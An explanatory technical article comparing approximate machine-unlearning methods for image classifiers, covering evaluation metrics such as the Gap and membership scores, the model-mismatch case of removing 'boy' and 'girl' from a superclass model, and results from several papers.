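# How approximate unlearning methods compare when the request does not match the model's labels

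## What is approximate unlearning, and how is its success measured?

Machine unlearning removes the influence of some training data from a trained machine learning model. Approximate unlearning does this by adjusting the model, usually with a small fraction of the computation needed to train it again. The adjusted model should behave as if the unwanted data had never been in the training set.

*We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) traces the term "unlearning" to a 2015 paper by Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang. Most of the early work responded to privacy law. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a "right to be forgotten", which a person may invoke after a company has already trained a model on their data. Deleting the record from the database doesn't undo its effect on the model's parameters. Researchers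 have since also sought to remove toxic language, copyrighted books, knowledge that could help someone build a weapon, and examples that an attacker planted in the training set.

### Classifiers, loss and features

Researchers have compared most of these methods on image classifiers, which assign each picture one label from a fixed list. CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small photographs, has a list of 100 labels and a coarser list of 20 superclasses, each covering five of those labels. The superclass "people", for instance, covers baby, boy, girl, man and woman. An engineer can train a classifier on either list.

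For each picture, the classifier outputs one probability per label and predicts the label with the highest probability. Its confidence on an example is the probability it gives the correct label. The training loss measures how bad the output is. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the confidence, so a confidence of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1 and a confidence of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. Training starts from random parameters, the millions of numbers that determine how the network turns pixels into probabilities. Gradient descent then changes them in many small steps, each in a direction that lowers the average loss over a batch of training examples.

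The network has a feature extractor, which turns a picture into a list of numbers called features, and a final layer, the classifier head, which turns the features into probabilities. After training, pictures that the network treats alike tend to have similar features, so the distance between two pictures' features is a rough measure of how alike they are to the model. Zhu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Decoupling the Class Label and the Target Concept in Machine Unlearning*, measure this distance just before the classifier head. The distance matters for unlearning because an update that shifts one picture's features will often shift those of nearby pictures too.

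### Retraining, and what replaces it

The obvious way to honour a removal request is to train a new model from scratch without the forget data, which are the training examples supplied with the request. The new model trains only on the retained data, which is everything it may still learn from, so the forget data can't have influenced it. This is called exact unlearning, and the new model is the retrained reference, the standard for judging every method that needs less computation. Strictly, the reference leaves out all the data of the target concept, meaning whatever the requester wants removed, and that can include more than the forget data.

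Retraining takes a lot of computation. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Model Sparsity Can Simplify Machine Unlearning*, needed about 43 minutes to retrain ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, on CIFAR-10, a ten-class relative of CIFAR-100. Fine-tuning the existing model on the retained data took about two and a half minutes. A single 43-minute run is manageable, but every new request requires another, and the computation grows with the data. Khalil, Setayesh and Li (2025), in *CoUn*, counted arithmetic operations and found that retraining the same kind of network took eight times as many on TinyImageNet, a larger collection of pictures, as on CIFAR-10.

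The field has mostly settled for approximate unlearning, although exact unlearning doesn't always require retraining on all the data. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, 2025) describes an exact method called SISA, which splits the training data into shards so that a deletion requires retraining on only a small part of it. This takes less computation than full retraining, but the engineer has to set up the split before training the original model. Another approach, certified removal, gives a statistical guarantee that the result is indistinguishable from a model that never had the data, though the original method covered only linear and logistic regression.

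What would a good approximation be, exactly? Training involves chance, in the starting parameters and in the order of the examples, so two retraining runs on identical data end with slightly different models. The fair comparison is therefore between two distributions of models. Triantafillou and colleagues give a definition that Seth Neel and colleagues proposed in 2021. An unlearning method satisfies it if, for every set R of possible models,

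Pr[retrained model in R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[unlearned model in R] + δ

Pr[unlearned model in R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[retrained model in R] + δ

When ε and δ are both zero the two distributions coincide and the unlearning is exact. Larger values permit a larger difference.

This standard is hard to test directly for deep networks, because nobody can readily estimate a distribution over millions of parameters, and methods that come with proofs tend to need strong assumptions about the model and the training algorithm. Most papers instead compare a few observable behaviours of the unlearned model with those of the retrained model. *Position* (2026), a critique of how loosely researchers use the word "unlearning", counts an intervention as unlearning only if it brings the model close to the retrained model under a stated measure of distance, so merely changing the model's outputs is not enough.

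### Forgetting a class and forgetting a random sample

Jia and colleagues divide requests into two main kinds. In class-wise forgetting, the forget data are all the training examples of one class. In random forgetting, they are a random sample drawn from every class, often 10% of the training set. The retrained reference behaves very differently in the two cases.

Khalil and colleagues show this with the trucks in CIFAR-10. They retrained one model without any truck pictures, then tested it on the trucks they had removed. It classified none of them correctly, because it had no examples from which to learn the label. It classified 69% as automobiles, 13% as airplanes and 13% as ships. They retrained a second model without a random tenth of the training set. That model classified 97.42% of the removed trucks correctly, because many other trucks remained in the training set. In this second case,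 an unlearning method that made a model fail on the removed trucks would move it away from the retrained reference.

According to Triantafillou and colleagues, unlearning in the classic sense removes only the additional knowledge a model gained from training on the forget data. The model keeps whatever it would have learned from the rest of the training data.

Some requests fit neither kind. For example, someone may ask for the removal of "boy" and "girl" from a model that predicts only superclasses, such as "people". The request covers whole classes, but the model has no label for either of them. Zhu and colleagues call this situation model mismatch. Their reference model, retrained without boys or girls, still labels 88.22% of the pictures of boys and girls "people", because it learned that superclass from babies, men and women.

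### Four scores and a clock

Papers in this field mostly report the same few measurements. Forget accuracy is the share of the target concept's training examples that the unlearned model still classifies correctly. Retain accuracy is the same share for the retained data, and it reveals damage to what the model should have kept. Test accuracy is measured on images that were never in the training set, so it shows whether the model still classifies new images well. For class-wise forgetting, Jia and colleagues leave the forgotten class out of the test set, because the model is supposed to fail on it. Run time is how long the unlearning takes, though some papers count operations instead.

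The fourth score needs more explanation. A membership inference test tries to tell from a model's output whether a given example was in its training data. It relies on a common habit of trained networks, which is to be more confident on examples they trained on than on new ones. *Exploring Nonlinear Pathway in Parameter Space for Machine Unlearning* (2025) sets out the usual version, which works from confidence alone:

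1. Take equal numbers of retained examples, which the model certainly trained on, and test examples, which it certainly did not.
2. Record the model's confidence on each, and train a simple classifier (a support vector classifier) to separate the two groups. In effect this finds a cut-off on the confidence scale.
3. Apply that classifier to the forget data and count how many examples land on the "not in training" side.

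The membership score is that count divided by the number of forget examples. A high score suggests that few traces of the forget data remain.

It only suggests this, as the retrained references show. None of them trained on any forget data, so a perfect test would give every one of them 100%. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Jia and colleagues, the reference does score 100% after class-wise forgetting, because a model that never learned a label puts almost no probability on it. After random forgetting, the reference scores only 13.12%, because the model recognises most of the unseen pictures with confidence and the test therefore classifies nearly seven in eight of them as training data. In the "boy" and "girl" case of Zhu and colleagues, the reference scores 25.78%. A membership score therefore means little unless it is compared with the reference's score, and *Towards Adversarial Evaluations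 for Inexact Machine Unlearning* (2022) adds that such tests depend heavily on the quality of the classifier they use.

These papers also differ in whether a higher score means more forgetting, so readers should check before comparing results. Jia and colleagues and Khalil and colleagues define "unlearning accuracy", or UA, as one minus forget accuracy, while Zhu and colleagues use the same name and abbreviation for forget accuracy itself. A model that misclassifies every picture of a forgotten class thus has a UA of 100 in the first two papers and 0 in the third. The direction of the membership score also varies. *Tackling Fake Forgetting through Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) reports the share of forget examples that the test still classifies as training data, so lower is better, and a score of 25.78 under the opposite convention would appear there as 74.22.

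### The Gap

Four scores are awkward to rank by, so researchers usually average them. Jia and colleagues introduced a "Disparity Average", and Zhu and colleagues call theirs the Gap. Write F, R, T and M for the unlearned model's forget accuracy, retain accuracy, test accuracy and membership score, and mark the retrained reference's values with an asterisk. Then

Gap = ¼ × ( |F − F\*| + |R − R\*| + |T − T\*| + |M − M\*| )

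A lower value is better, and zero means that the unlearned model matches the reference on all four metrics. The formula does not include run time. The conflicting definitions of UA do not affect the result, because subtracting both models' values from 100 leaves the distance between them unchanged.

Here is the calculation for one method, fine-tuning, when the request is to remove "boy" and "girl" from a model that predicts superclasses. The figures are percentages from Zhu and colleagues.

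| | Retrained reference | Fine-tuning | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget accuracy | 88.22 | 92.67 | 4.45 |
| Retain accuracy | 98.58 | 95.02 | 3.56 |
| Test accuracy | 78.50 | 79.34 | 0.84 |
| Membership score | 25.78 | 16.33 | 9.45 |

The differences add up to 18.30, and dividing by four gives a Gap of 4.58. More than half of the total comes from the membership score. Fine-tuning has forgotten slightly too little, because the model recognises more of the boys and girls than the reference does, and more of them still look like training data. Its test accuracy is higher than the reference's, which the formula also counts as an error. This run was favourable, since fine-tuning's Gap averaged 6.34 when Zhu and colleagues repeated the experiment with different random seeds. Fine-tuning took about a ninth as long as retraining.

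*Sample-Grained Approximate Unlearning with Provable Per-Sample Bounds* (Xiao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) combines the three accuracies into a different score, named Tug-of-War. It expresses each accuracy's difference from the reference as a fraction of the reference's value, subtracts each fraction from one and multiplies the three results. The fine-tuning row scores about 0.91, where 1 is a perfect match. In the paper's form, the score is undefined when the reference's forget accuracy is zero, as it normally is in class-wise forgetting. Xiao and colleagues also note that any average over a dataset can hide failures on individual examples. *Not Every Subject Should Stay* (2026), which studies software that recognises how engaged a person is, instead measures how much of the gap between the original model's accuracy and the retrained model's accuracy the update has closed.

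All of these scores measure closeness to the reference, so a low forget accuracy does not necessarily mean success. If an update left retain and test accuracy exactly at their reference values but made the model get every boy and girl wrong, forget accuracy would fall to zero, 88.22 points below the reference. That difference alone would add about 22 points to the Gap, nearly five times fine-tuning's entire Gap. The penalty is fair because a model trained on babies, men and women wouldn't ordinarily recognise all of them as people but fail on every boy and girl, so the pattern of errors would itself reveal what someone had asked to remove.

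## How do fine-tuning, sparsity and scrubbing methods make a model forget?

An unlearning method has to change a model's behavior on the forget data without harming its behavior on other data. Five methods use the retained data to limit this harm. Fine-tuning and L1-sparse unlearning train only on the retained data. NegGrad+ and SCRUB train on both sets, but on the forget data they push the model away from what it learned. Fisher-noise scrubbing adds random noise to the model's parameters instead of training the model, adding the least to the parameters that most affect its predictions on the retained data.

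### Fine-tuning

To fine-tune, an engineer takes the original model and continues ordinary gradient descent on the retained data, minimising

L_retain(θ) = average cross-entropy loss over the retained data

where θ stands for all the parameters, or weights, of the network. Retraining minimises exactly the same quantity, but it starts from random weights and runs for much longer. Fine-tuning starts from weights that already reflect the forget data and stops after a few epochs (an epoch is one pass through the data). Jia and colleagues used ten.

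Fine-tuning on the retained data is usually said to work through catastrophic forgetting, in which a network that trains on a new task tends to lose its ability at an old one because nothing in the new training preserves the weights that the old task needed. But the retained data are hardly a new task. The model already fits them almost perfectly, so the loss and its gradients are small and the weights barely move. The learning rate, which scales each step, therefore matters a great deal. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net* (Golatkar, Achille and Soatto, 2019) uses a slightly large one to encourage forgetting. Jia and colleagues searched between 0.00001 and 0.1 and chose 0.01 for CIFAR-10.

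Early results for fine-tuning were poor. When Golatkar and colleagues tried to remove one CIFAR-10 class from a small image network, the fine-tuned model still recognised 90% of that class's training pictures, while the retrained reference recognised none. In 2023 experiments by Jia and colleagues, forget accuracy after fine-tuning averaged 77.47% with ResNet-18 and was 91.44% with a Swin Transformer. Retain and test accuracy both stayed within about half a point of the reference.

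Fine-tuning did better on random forgetting, where the reference itself classifies most of the forget data correctly. On CIFAR-10, its average difference from the reference was 2.74 points, the lowest of the four approximate methods that Jia and colleagues ran on an unpruned network. It did worse on CIFAR-100, which is harder to generalise on. There the reference correctly classified 75.24% of the randomly chosen forget data and the fine-tuned model 99.22%, so the fine-tuned model had kept nearly everything it had memorised.

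These numbers don't show how well fine-tuning works in general. Zhu and colleagues also fine-tuned a ResNet-18 to remove a CIFAR-10 class, but their forget accuracy was 1.07%, not 77.47%. Different training settings most likely explain the gap.

Low accuracy on the forget data also doesn't show that the information is gone. Golatkar and colleagues tested for this with relearn time, the number of epochs a model needs to learn the forget data again. A model that relearns very quickly probably still holds much of the information in its weights. Their fine-tuned models quickly returned to perfect accuracy on the forget data. Their follow-up, *Forgetting Outside the Box* (2020), again found that fine-tuning on the retained data does not remove the information from the weights.

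### L1-sparse unlearning

Jia and colleagues looked for a way to make models forget more during fine-tuning without slowing it down. They started from pruning, which sets a large share of a network's weights to zero, usually to make the network smaller. Pruned networks often still perform well.

Their argument concerns the removal of a single training example. During training, the example moved the weights by one small step, and the obvious way to undo that step is to add its gradient back (this is gradient ascent, which several other methods use as a building block). Unfortunately the example also had knock-on effects. Its step left the weights in a slightly different place, so every later gradient was slightly different too, and adding back one gradient doesn't reverse any of that. What remains is the unlearning error, the distance between the unlearned weights and the retrained ones. Building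 on earlier work by Anvith Thudi and colleagues, Jia and colleagues derive an approximate upper limit for it:

error ≤ ½ · η² · (t − 1) · ‖m ⊙ (θ_t − θ_0)‖ · σ(m)

Here η is the learning rate and t is the number of training steps. The mask m has a 1 for every weight kept after pruning and a 0 for every weight removed. The expression between the double bars is how far the kept weights moved during training. The last factor, σ(m), is the steepest curvature of the loss along those weights, where curvature measures how fast the gradient changes when a weight changes. For a given training run, removing a weight can only lower these last two factors or leave them unchanged, so more pruning gives a smaller upper bound on the error.

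The limit applies only to gradient ascent on one example, ignores smaller terms, and gives the maximum error, not the actual error. For other methods and for whole classes, the evidence that pruning helps comes from experiments. Jia and colleagues pruned 95% of the weights of a ResNet-18 and then fine-tuned it to forget a CIFAR-10 class. Accuracy on the forgotten class was 26.36%, compared with 77.47% when they fine-tuned without pruning, and the average difference from the retrained reference model was 11.50 points instead of 25.78. Part of that comparison uses a weaker reference, though, because the model retrained at 95% sparsity had a test accuracy of 91.80%, compared with 94.83% without pruning.

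The pruning method also matters. Jia and colleagues mainly used one-shot magnitude pruning, which removes the original model's smallest weights in a single step. A more elaborate method, which alternates between pruning and training many times, gave the best test accuracy but did not improve forgetting. Which weights it keeps depends heavily on the training data, including the data to be forgotten, so some of that data's influence remains in the pruning mask.

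L1-sparse unlearning combines the pruning and the fine-tuning in a single run. It minimises

L_retain(θ) + λ · (|θ₁| + |θ₂| + … )

The sum of absolute values is called the L1 norm, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. At every step the penalty pulls each weight towards zero by the same small amount, whatever its size. If a weight helps the model fit the retained data, shrinking it raises the loss on those data, and gradient descent pushes the weight back. A weight that mattered only for the forget data isn't pushed back, so it keeps shrinking. The method needs no forget data and takes about as long as fine-tuning. It leaves many weights very small but doesn't force any to exactly zero, so the network isn't pruned in the strict sense.

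The 2023 results for class-wise forgetting were much better than those of plain fine-tuning. The table gives percentages from Jia and colleagues. SVHN is a collection of photographed house numbers, and ImageNet is a large collection of photographs. The reference's forget accuracy is zero throughout.

| | Forget accuracy, fine-tuning | Forget accuracy, L1-sparse | Test accuracy, reference | Test accuracy, fine-tuning | Test accuracy, L1-sparse |
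|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 77.47 | 0.00 | 94.83 | 94.31 | 93.40 |
| CIFAR-100 | 85.00 | 6.89 | 73.74 | 74.88 | 70.68 |
| SVHN | 88.52 | 0.00 | 95.71 | 95.99 | 95.88 |
| ImageNet | 36.40 | 0.15 | 69.49 | 69.80 | 68.01 |

The penalty lowered test accuracy by between 0.1 and about 4 points compared with plain fine-tuning, and a badly chosen λ can reduce it much more. Jia and colleagues searched for λ between 0.00001 and 0.1, weighing forgetting against test accuracy, and settled near 0.0005. They also tried varying λ during the run. In a random-forgetting experiment on CIFAR-10, where the reference scored 94.42% on the test set, plain fine-tuning scored 90.13%. Adding a constant penalty gave 87.30%, a penalty that grew during the run gave 90.63%, and one that declined from a high start gave 91.26%. The declining schedule shrinks the weights early and leaves the later epochs to recover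 accuracy.

L1-sparse unlearning reduced accuracy more in experiments by Zhu and colleagues, who removed "boy" and "girl" from a CIFAR-100 model that had a separate label for each. It made the model forget both classes completely, but retain accuracy was 82.00%, compared with 97.85% for the reference, and test accuracy was 65.08%, compared with 76.03%.

### Fisher-noise scrubbing

Researchers use the word "scrubbing" for two methods that have little in common. Golatkar and colleagues, who proposed the older one, were concerned about an attacker who can read the model's weights as well as its outputs. Their method therefore has to make the weights, and not just the predictions, look as if the model had never been trained on the forget data.

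Their solution was to blur the weights with random noise. Enough noise would erase everything, including what the model should keep, so the method adjusts the amount for each weight according to its Fisher information. This is a measure of how strongly the model's output probabilities respond to a small change in the weight, averaged over the retained data. The procedure is:

1. Calculate the Fisher information F of each weight on the retained data.
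2. For each weight, draw a random number n from a bell curve centred on zero.
3. Replace the weight θ with θ + s · n / F^¼, where s sets the overall amount of noise.

A weight whose Fisher information is 10,000 times smaller than another's receives noise ten times as large. The hope is that the weights that barely affect the model's output on the retained data are the ones that carried information about the forget data.

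In the full theory, the method first moves the weights in a single calculated jump to where the retained data's loss should be lowest, then adds noise to cover the remaining error. The jump requires an accurate estimate of the curvature of the loss. Golatkar and colleagues found their low-compute estimate too crude for deep networks, so they left the jump out. Without it, the method works only if the original weights are already close to the retrained ones. This requires the forget data to be a small part of the training set and the training to be stable, meaning that two runs with the same random seed end up close together even if a few examples are missing from one of them.

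In the 2019 experiments, Fisher forgetting came close to the reference model on the data to be forgotten but lowered accuracy on other data. For a request to forget 100 pictures from one CIFAR-10 class, forget accuracy was 76.7%, against the reference's 80.7%. Retain accuracy fell from 100% to 92.0%, and test accuracy was 80.2%, against the reference's 85.4%. The best evidence for the method is its relearn time, which was longer than that of the simpler methods and closer to that of a model that had never seen the data. A year later, *Forgetting Outside the Box* reported that Fisher forgetting causes high error on retained and test data when it forgets as much as that paper's new method.

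It is also slow, because calculating the Fisher information makes poor use of graphics processors. Jia and colleagues needed 38.91 minutes for it on CIFAR-10, compared with 43.23 minutes for retraining. They also note that the official implementation deletes the forgotten class from the network's output layer. None of the other methods they tested does this, which matters when comparing results.

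### NegGrad+

Neither fine-tuning nor the L1 penalty looks at the forget data, and Fisher noise has no direction. A more direct approach is to raise the loss on the forget data while keeping it low on the retained data. Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning*, called this NegGrad+ and proposed it as a stronger baseline than gradient ascent on the forget data alone. It minimises

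β · (average loss on retained data) − (1 − β) · (average loss on forget data)

with β between 0 and 1. Lowering this total means ordinary training on the retained data and training in reverse on the forget data, at the same time.

Kurmanji and colleagues set β to 0.9999 in their larger experiments, which gives the retained term 9,999 times the weight of the forget term. The forget term needs a small weight because the loss on an example has no upper limit. It is about 13.8 at a confidence of one in a million and keeps rising as the confidence falls. The retained loss can't go below zero, so if the forget term had much weight, the easiest way to lower the total would be to keep raising the forget loss, whatever happened to the retained data. Kurmanji and colleagues found that training diverges quickly when β is small.

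### SCRUB

Kurmanji and colleagues introduced the newer kind of scrubbing, SCRUB, in the same paper. It borrows a technique from model compression in which a student network learns from the outputs of a teacher network. In SCRUB, the teacher is the original model with its weights frozen, and the student starts as a copy. Training keeps the student's outputs close to the teacher's on the retained data and drives them apart on the forget data.

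To measure how far apart two outputs are, SCRUB uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the teacher gives label k the probability p_k and the student gives it q_k, then for a picture x

d(x) = Σ_k p_k · log(p_k / q_k)

This is zero when the two outputs are identical and grows as they separate. The student minimises the sum of three terms:

- **Agreement:** α · (average of d over the retained data)
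- **Labels:** γ · (average cross-entropy loss on the retained data)
- **Disagreement:** − (average of d over the forget data)

SCRUB's label term is the fine-tuning objective. Its disagreement term resembles the negative half of NegGrad+. However, NegGrad+ lowers the model's confidence in the picture's training label, whereas SCRUB moves the student's whole output away from the teacher's, whatever the teacher's output was.

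Kurmanji and colleagues found it hard to minimise all three terms at once, because the terms interfered with one another and made the loss swing back and forth. They therefore train the student for one epoch on the forget data with only the disagreement term, then for one epoch on the retained data with the other two, and repeat. After a set number of rounds the disagreement epochs stop, and in some set-ups one or more further epochs on the retained data repair the remaining damage. The learning rate starts at 0.0005 and declines during training, which they describe as crucial for controlling the swings.

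The experiment that removed a class from CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 used two disagreement epochs and three repair epochs on the retained data, with batch sizes chosen to control the number of steps. With about 4,000 forget pictures in batches of 512, a disagreement epoch has only about eight steps. A repair epoch, with 36,000 pictures in batches of 128, has about 280. The whole run has roughly 16 disagreement steps and 840 repair steps.

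The 2023 results for that request, averaged over three runs, are below. The first three columns are percentages, which Kurmanji and colleagues report as error rates. The last column shows how many times faster than retraining each method ran.

| | Forget accuracy | Retain accuracy | Test accuracy | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 0.00 | 100.00 | 85.28 | 1 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.00 | 100.00 | 83.59 | 3.8 |
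| Fisher-noise scrubbing | 0.00 | 97.55 | 73.58 | 0.08 |
| NegGrad+ | 8.74 | 98.26 | 82.16 | 3.4 |
| SCRUB | 0.00 | 99.49 | 84.27 | 7.84 |

SCRUB came closest to the reference and was the fastest. NegGrad+ did fairly well here but was less reliable. For the same kind of request on Lacuna-10, a set of celebrity faces, it left forget accuracy at 85.10%, while SCRUB reduced it to zero.

Kurmanji and colleagues also tested whether unlearning could repair a model trained on mislabelled data. They swapped the labels of 50 pictures in each of two classes, trained a model on the altered data, and then asked each method to forget the 100 mislabelled pictures. On 200 test pictures from the two classes, the original model mistook one class for the other 92 times on average. Fine-tuning reduced this to about 79, NegGrad+ to 69 and SCRUB to about 20. SCRUB's result was close to that of a model retrained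 without the mislabelled pictures, which made 18 such mistakes.

### Rewinding

SCRUB is designed to make the model as wrong as possible on the forget data. Kurmanji and colleagues consider this right for some purposes, such as removing a harmful bias, but not for privacy, because an unusually high error can reveal the request. When the request was to forget 100 pictures from one CIFAR-10 class, ResNet-18's accuracy on them was 29.67% after SCRUB, compared with 70.33% for the reference.

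Nobody can correct this by looking up the reference's accuracy, since that would mean retraining the model. Rewinding estimates it instead:

1. Set aside some pictures of the same kind as the forget data that were never in the training set. If the forget data all belong to one class, take held-out pictures of that class.
2. Run SCRUB as usual and save a copy of the model after every epoch.
3. Measure the final model's error on the held-out pictures.
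4. Go back to the saved copy whose error on the forget data comes closest to that number.

The reasoning is that the final model has forgotten as much as it will, so whatever it still gets right on the held-out pictures must come from general knowledge gained from the retained data. A model that never trained on the forget data would have that knowledge too.

Kurmanji and colleagues tested this with an attack that tries to tell forgotten pictures from ones that the model never saw. Against a perfect defence, the attack would be right 50% of the time, no better than chance. With ResNet-18 and requests covering part of a class, it was right 78.00% of the time against plain SCRUB, 58.67% against SCRUB with rewinding and 54.00% against the retrained reference. A second attack needed much more computation. They trained 256 models on random halves of the data and ran each unlearning method on thousands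 of forget sets, so that the attacker could learn what forgotten examples typically look like. SCRUB with rewinding also resisted this attack better than the other approximate methods.

Rewinding can only correct a forget error that is too high. If the run stops before the model has forgotten enough, it has no better copy to return to, which Kurmanji and colleagues list as a limitation.

### How the disagreement term can wreck a model

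Like the forget loss in NegGrad+, the disagreement term has no natural stopping point. If the original model gives "truck" a probability of 0.99 for some picture, d grows without limit as the student's probability for "truck" approaches zero. Lowering that probability changes weights that the student also uses for the retained pictures. When Kurmanji and colleagues trained with the disagreement term alone, accuracy on the retained data and on new pictures fell along with forget accuracy.

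The result therefore depends mainly on the balance between disagreement epochs and epochs of training on the retained data. With too few disagreement epochs, training on the retained data brought the forgotten knowledge back. With equal numbers of both and no repair epochs at the end, no point in the run produced a model that had forgotten enough and still worked well. The weights α and γ mattered less, and retain error stayed low when both were varied between 0.1 and 3.

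When Zhu and colleagues later ran SCRUB on ordinary class-wise requests, it came closer to the reference on CIFAR-100 than any other existing method they tested, with a retain accuracy of 99.98%. On CIFAR-10, however, its retain accuracy was 12.92%, hardly better than guessing among the nine remaining classes. Disagreement that was too strong for the settings would explain this collapse, but Zhu and colleagues do not examine its cause. In the model-mismatch case, where "boy" and "girl" fall inside "people", SCRUB's retain accuracy was also low, at 11.25%.

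### What each method assumes about the request

Fine-tuning relies on the retained data not teaching what the model should forget. This is true for trucks in CIFAR-10, where no retained picture has the label "truck". It isn't true for boys and girls when the model labels them only as "people", but this does little harm because the retrained reference also labels most of them "people".

L1-sparse unlearning works only if the forget data relies on weights that the retained data does not need. A class with its own label plausibly has such weights, at least in the final layer. Boys and girls share their label with three other classes, so it is less clear which weights, if any, the penalty could remove to make the model forget only them.

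Fisher-noise scrubbing requires a small forget set. Golatkar and colleagues calculated an upper bound on the information left in the weights, and on CIFAR-10 it was about fourteen times as high after removing a whole class as after removing 100 images. Deleting a class from the output layer also requires the model to have an output for exactly the thing to be removed, so this method can't remove "boy" from a model that predicts only the broader class "people".

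NegGrad+ trains the model to stop predicting the label on each forget picture. With superclass labels, that label is also correct for the retained classes in the same superclass, so one half of the objective raises the model's confidence in "people" for a man while the other half lowers it for a boy. SCRUB has the same problem whenever the retrained reference would give the same output for a boy as the teacher does.

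Rewinding could soften this, but it requires held-out pictures of boys and girls. If the available pictures are labelled only "people", someone would have to pick these out by hand. Rewinding also takes its target error from the final model. If the disagreement epochs have already taught that model to get boys wrong in general, it will get the held-out boys wrong too, and the target error will be too high.

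All five methods also take the division into forget and retained data as given. If somebody wants "people" removed but marks only the examples of boys and girls for forgetting, the babies, men and women stay in the retained data, and each method is meant to preserve what the model has learned about them.

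## How do gradient ascent, relabelling, boundary shifting and influence estimates work?

Fine-tuning, NegGrad+ and SCRUB spend most of their time on the retained data. For a request to remove one class of CIFAR-10, a pass over the forget data takes about a ninth as long as a pass over the retained data. Several methods train only on the forget data, so they run very fast, but nothing in their training protects what the model should keep.

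Gradient ascent trains the model to be wrong about the forget data. Random labelling trains the model on the forget pictures with randomly chosen wrong labels, and Boundary Unlearning chooses the wrong labels more carefully. Influence unlearning calculates a single change to the weights instead of training. SalUn uses random labelling but updates only selected weights. Its usual version also trains on the retained data, which makes it a mixed method.

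*SalUn* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested all of these methods with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The last column of the table is for a request to remove a random tenth of the training set, and the other columns are for the removal of one class.

| | Forget accuracy | Retain accuracy | Test accuracy | Membership score | Minutes | Gap | Gap, random tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 0.00 | 100.00 | 92.47 | 100.00 | 41.93 | 0 | 0 |
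| Gradient ascent | 0.09 | 38.92 | 38.18 | 99.98 | 0.13 | 28.87 | 4.12 |
| Random labelling | 10.67 | 99.92 | 94.52 | 100.00 | 2.45 | 3.20 | 7.15 |
| SalUn | 0.09 | 99.93 | 94.56 | 100.00 | 2.46 | 0.56 | 1.15 |
| Boundary Shrink | 20.40 | 97.79 | 91.94 | 93.42 | 0.41 | 7.43 | 2.67 |
| Boundary Expand | 20.87 | 97.71 | 91.88 | 93.60 | 0.25 | 7.54 | 2.76 |
| Influence unlearning | 2.98 | 94.78 | 89.10 | 99.13 | 3.25 | 3.11 | 4.06 |

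### Gradient ascent

Ordinary training subtracts the gradient of the loss from the weights, which lowers the loss. Gradient ascent adds it, using only the forget data:

θ ← θ + η · (gradient of the average loss on the forget data)

Golatkar and colleagues used this method as a simple baseline in 2019. *Unrolling SGD* (2021), by Anvith Thudi and colleagues, partly justified it. They use a Taylor expansion of the training run to approximate each example's effect on the weights by its gradient at the initial weights, then unlearn the example by reversing that effect in a single step. They also propose a modified training loss that reduces the unlearning error, but the model has to be trained with that loss from the start.

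Researchers now run gradient ascent by taking the gradient at the current weights and repeating the step many times, so the argument from the Taylor expansion no longer applies. Fan and colleagues ran it for five epochs and searched for a learning rate between 0.00001 and 0.001.

When should it stop? The loss has no upper limit, and the arithmetic of the updates makes matters worse. The last layer of a classifier gives each label k a score z_k, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

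p_k = e^(z_k) / (sum of e^(z_j) over all labels j)

If p is the model's confidence in the correct label, a step of gradient ascent pushes that label's score down in proportion to 1 − p. When the confidence is 0.99, 1 − p is 0.01. Once the confidence has dropped to 0.01, 1 − p is 0.99, so the push is about a hundred times stronger. The push keeps growing as the confidence falls, whereas in ordinary training it fades as the model learns the picture.

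Many runs should therefore do almost nothing or far too much, and Fan and colleagues observed both. For the random tenth, forget accuracy after gradient ascent was 99.31%, compared with 94.76% for the reference, so the model had forgotten hardly anything. Ascent removed the single class almost completely, but the model then got more than 60% of the retained pictures wrong.

Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern with a stricter test in *Ascent Fails to Forget*. They compared how far the correct label's score led the others on each picture in 100 unlearned models and 100 retrained ones. They used a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 and tried many settings and several kinds of forget set. Most runs either stayed close to the original model or broke it, and adding descent steps on the retained data did not reliably help. These extra steps worked in one favourable case,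 but removing 0.2% of the data took about a quarter of the computation needed for retraining.

When the request covered only ten random pictures, some runs of plain gradient ascent came close to the reference. But this required the right learning rate and stopping point, which an engineer could have identified only by comparing the result with a retrained model. The model also seems to unlearn different examples at different speeds, so one stopping point may not suit them all.

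For random forget sets, where a low forget accuracy is the wrong goal anyway, Mavrothalassitis and colleagues calculate how far the reference's forget accuracy is likely to stray from its test accuracy. If there are n forget pictures, then for the reference

Pr[ |test accuracy − forget accuracy| ≥ ε ] ≤ 2 · e^(−2nε²)

With 5,000 pictures to forget, the chance that the two accuracies differ by three points or more is at most about 1 in 4,000. This bound does not apply to removing a class, where the data to forget differ systematically from the rest of the data.

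They also analysed logistic regression, a simple classifier whose solutions they could write down exactly. For forget sets of certain sizes, combining ascent on the forget data with descent on the retained data moved the weights away from the retrained solution from the start. In those cases no stopping time helps, and leaving the model unchanged would give a better result.

Researchers still use gradient ascent, mostly with something to limit its effect. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) combines ascent on the forget data with ordinary training on the retained data, and uses a smaller step for the ascent than for the training. NegGrad+ limits ascent in a similar way.

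### Random labelling

Random labelling replaces the label y of each forget picture with a random label y\* and then trains in the ordinary direction:

L_random(θ) = average cross-entropy loss over the forget data, with y\* in place of y

This loss can't go below zero, so training can settle at a minimum, unlike gradient ascent, but the resulting model still differs from the reference. If the random labels stay fixed, as in the algorithm of Fan and colleagues, the loss is lowest when the model confidently gives each truck its own arbitrary label, such as "frog" for one and "ship" for the next. If the labels are redrawn at every step, the loss is lowest, at about 2.2, when the model spreads its probability evenly over the nine wrong labels. Khalil and colleagues found that a model retrained without trucks instead labels most of them automobiles.

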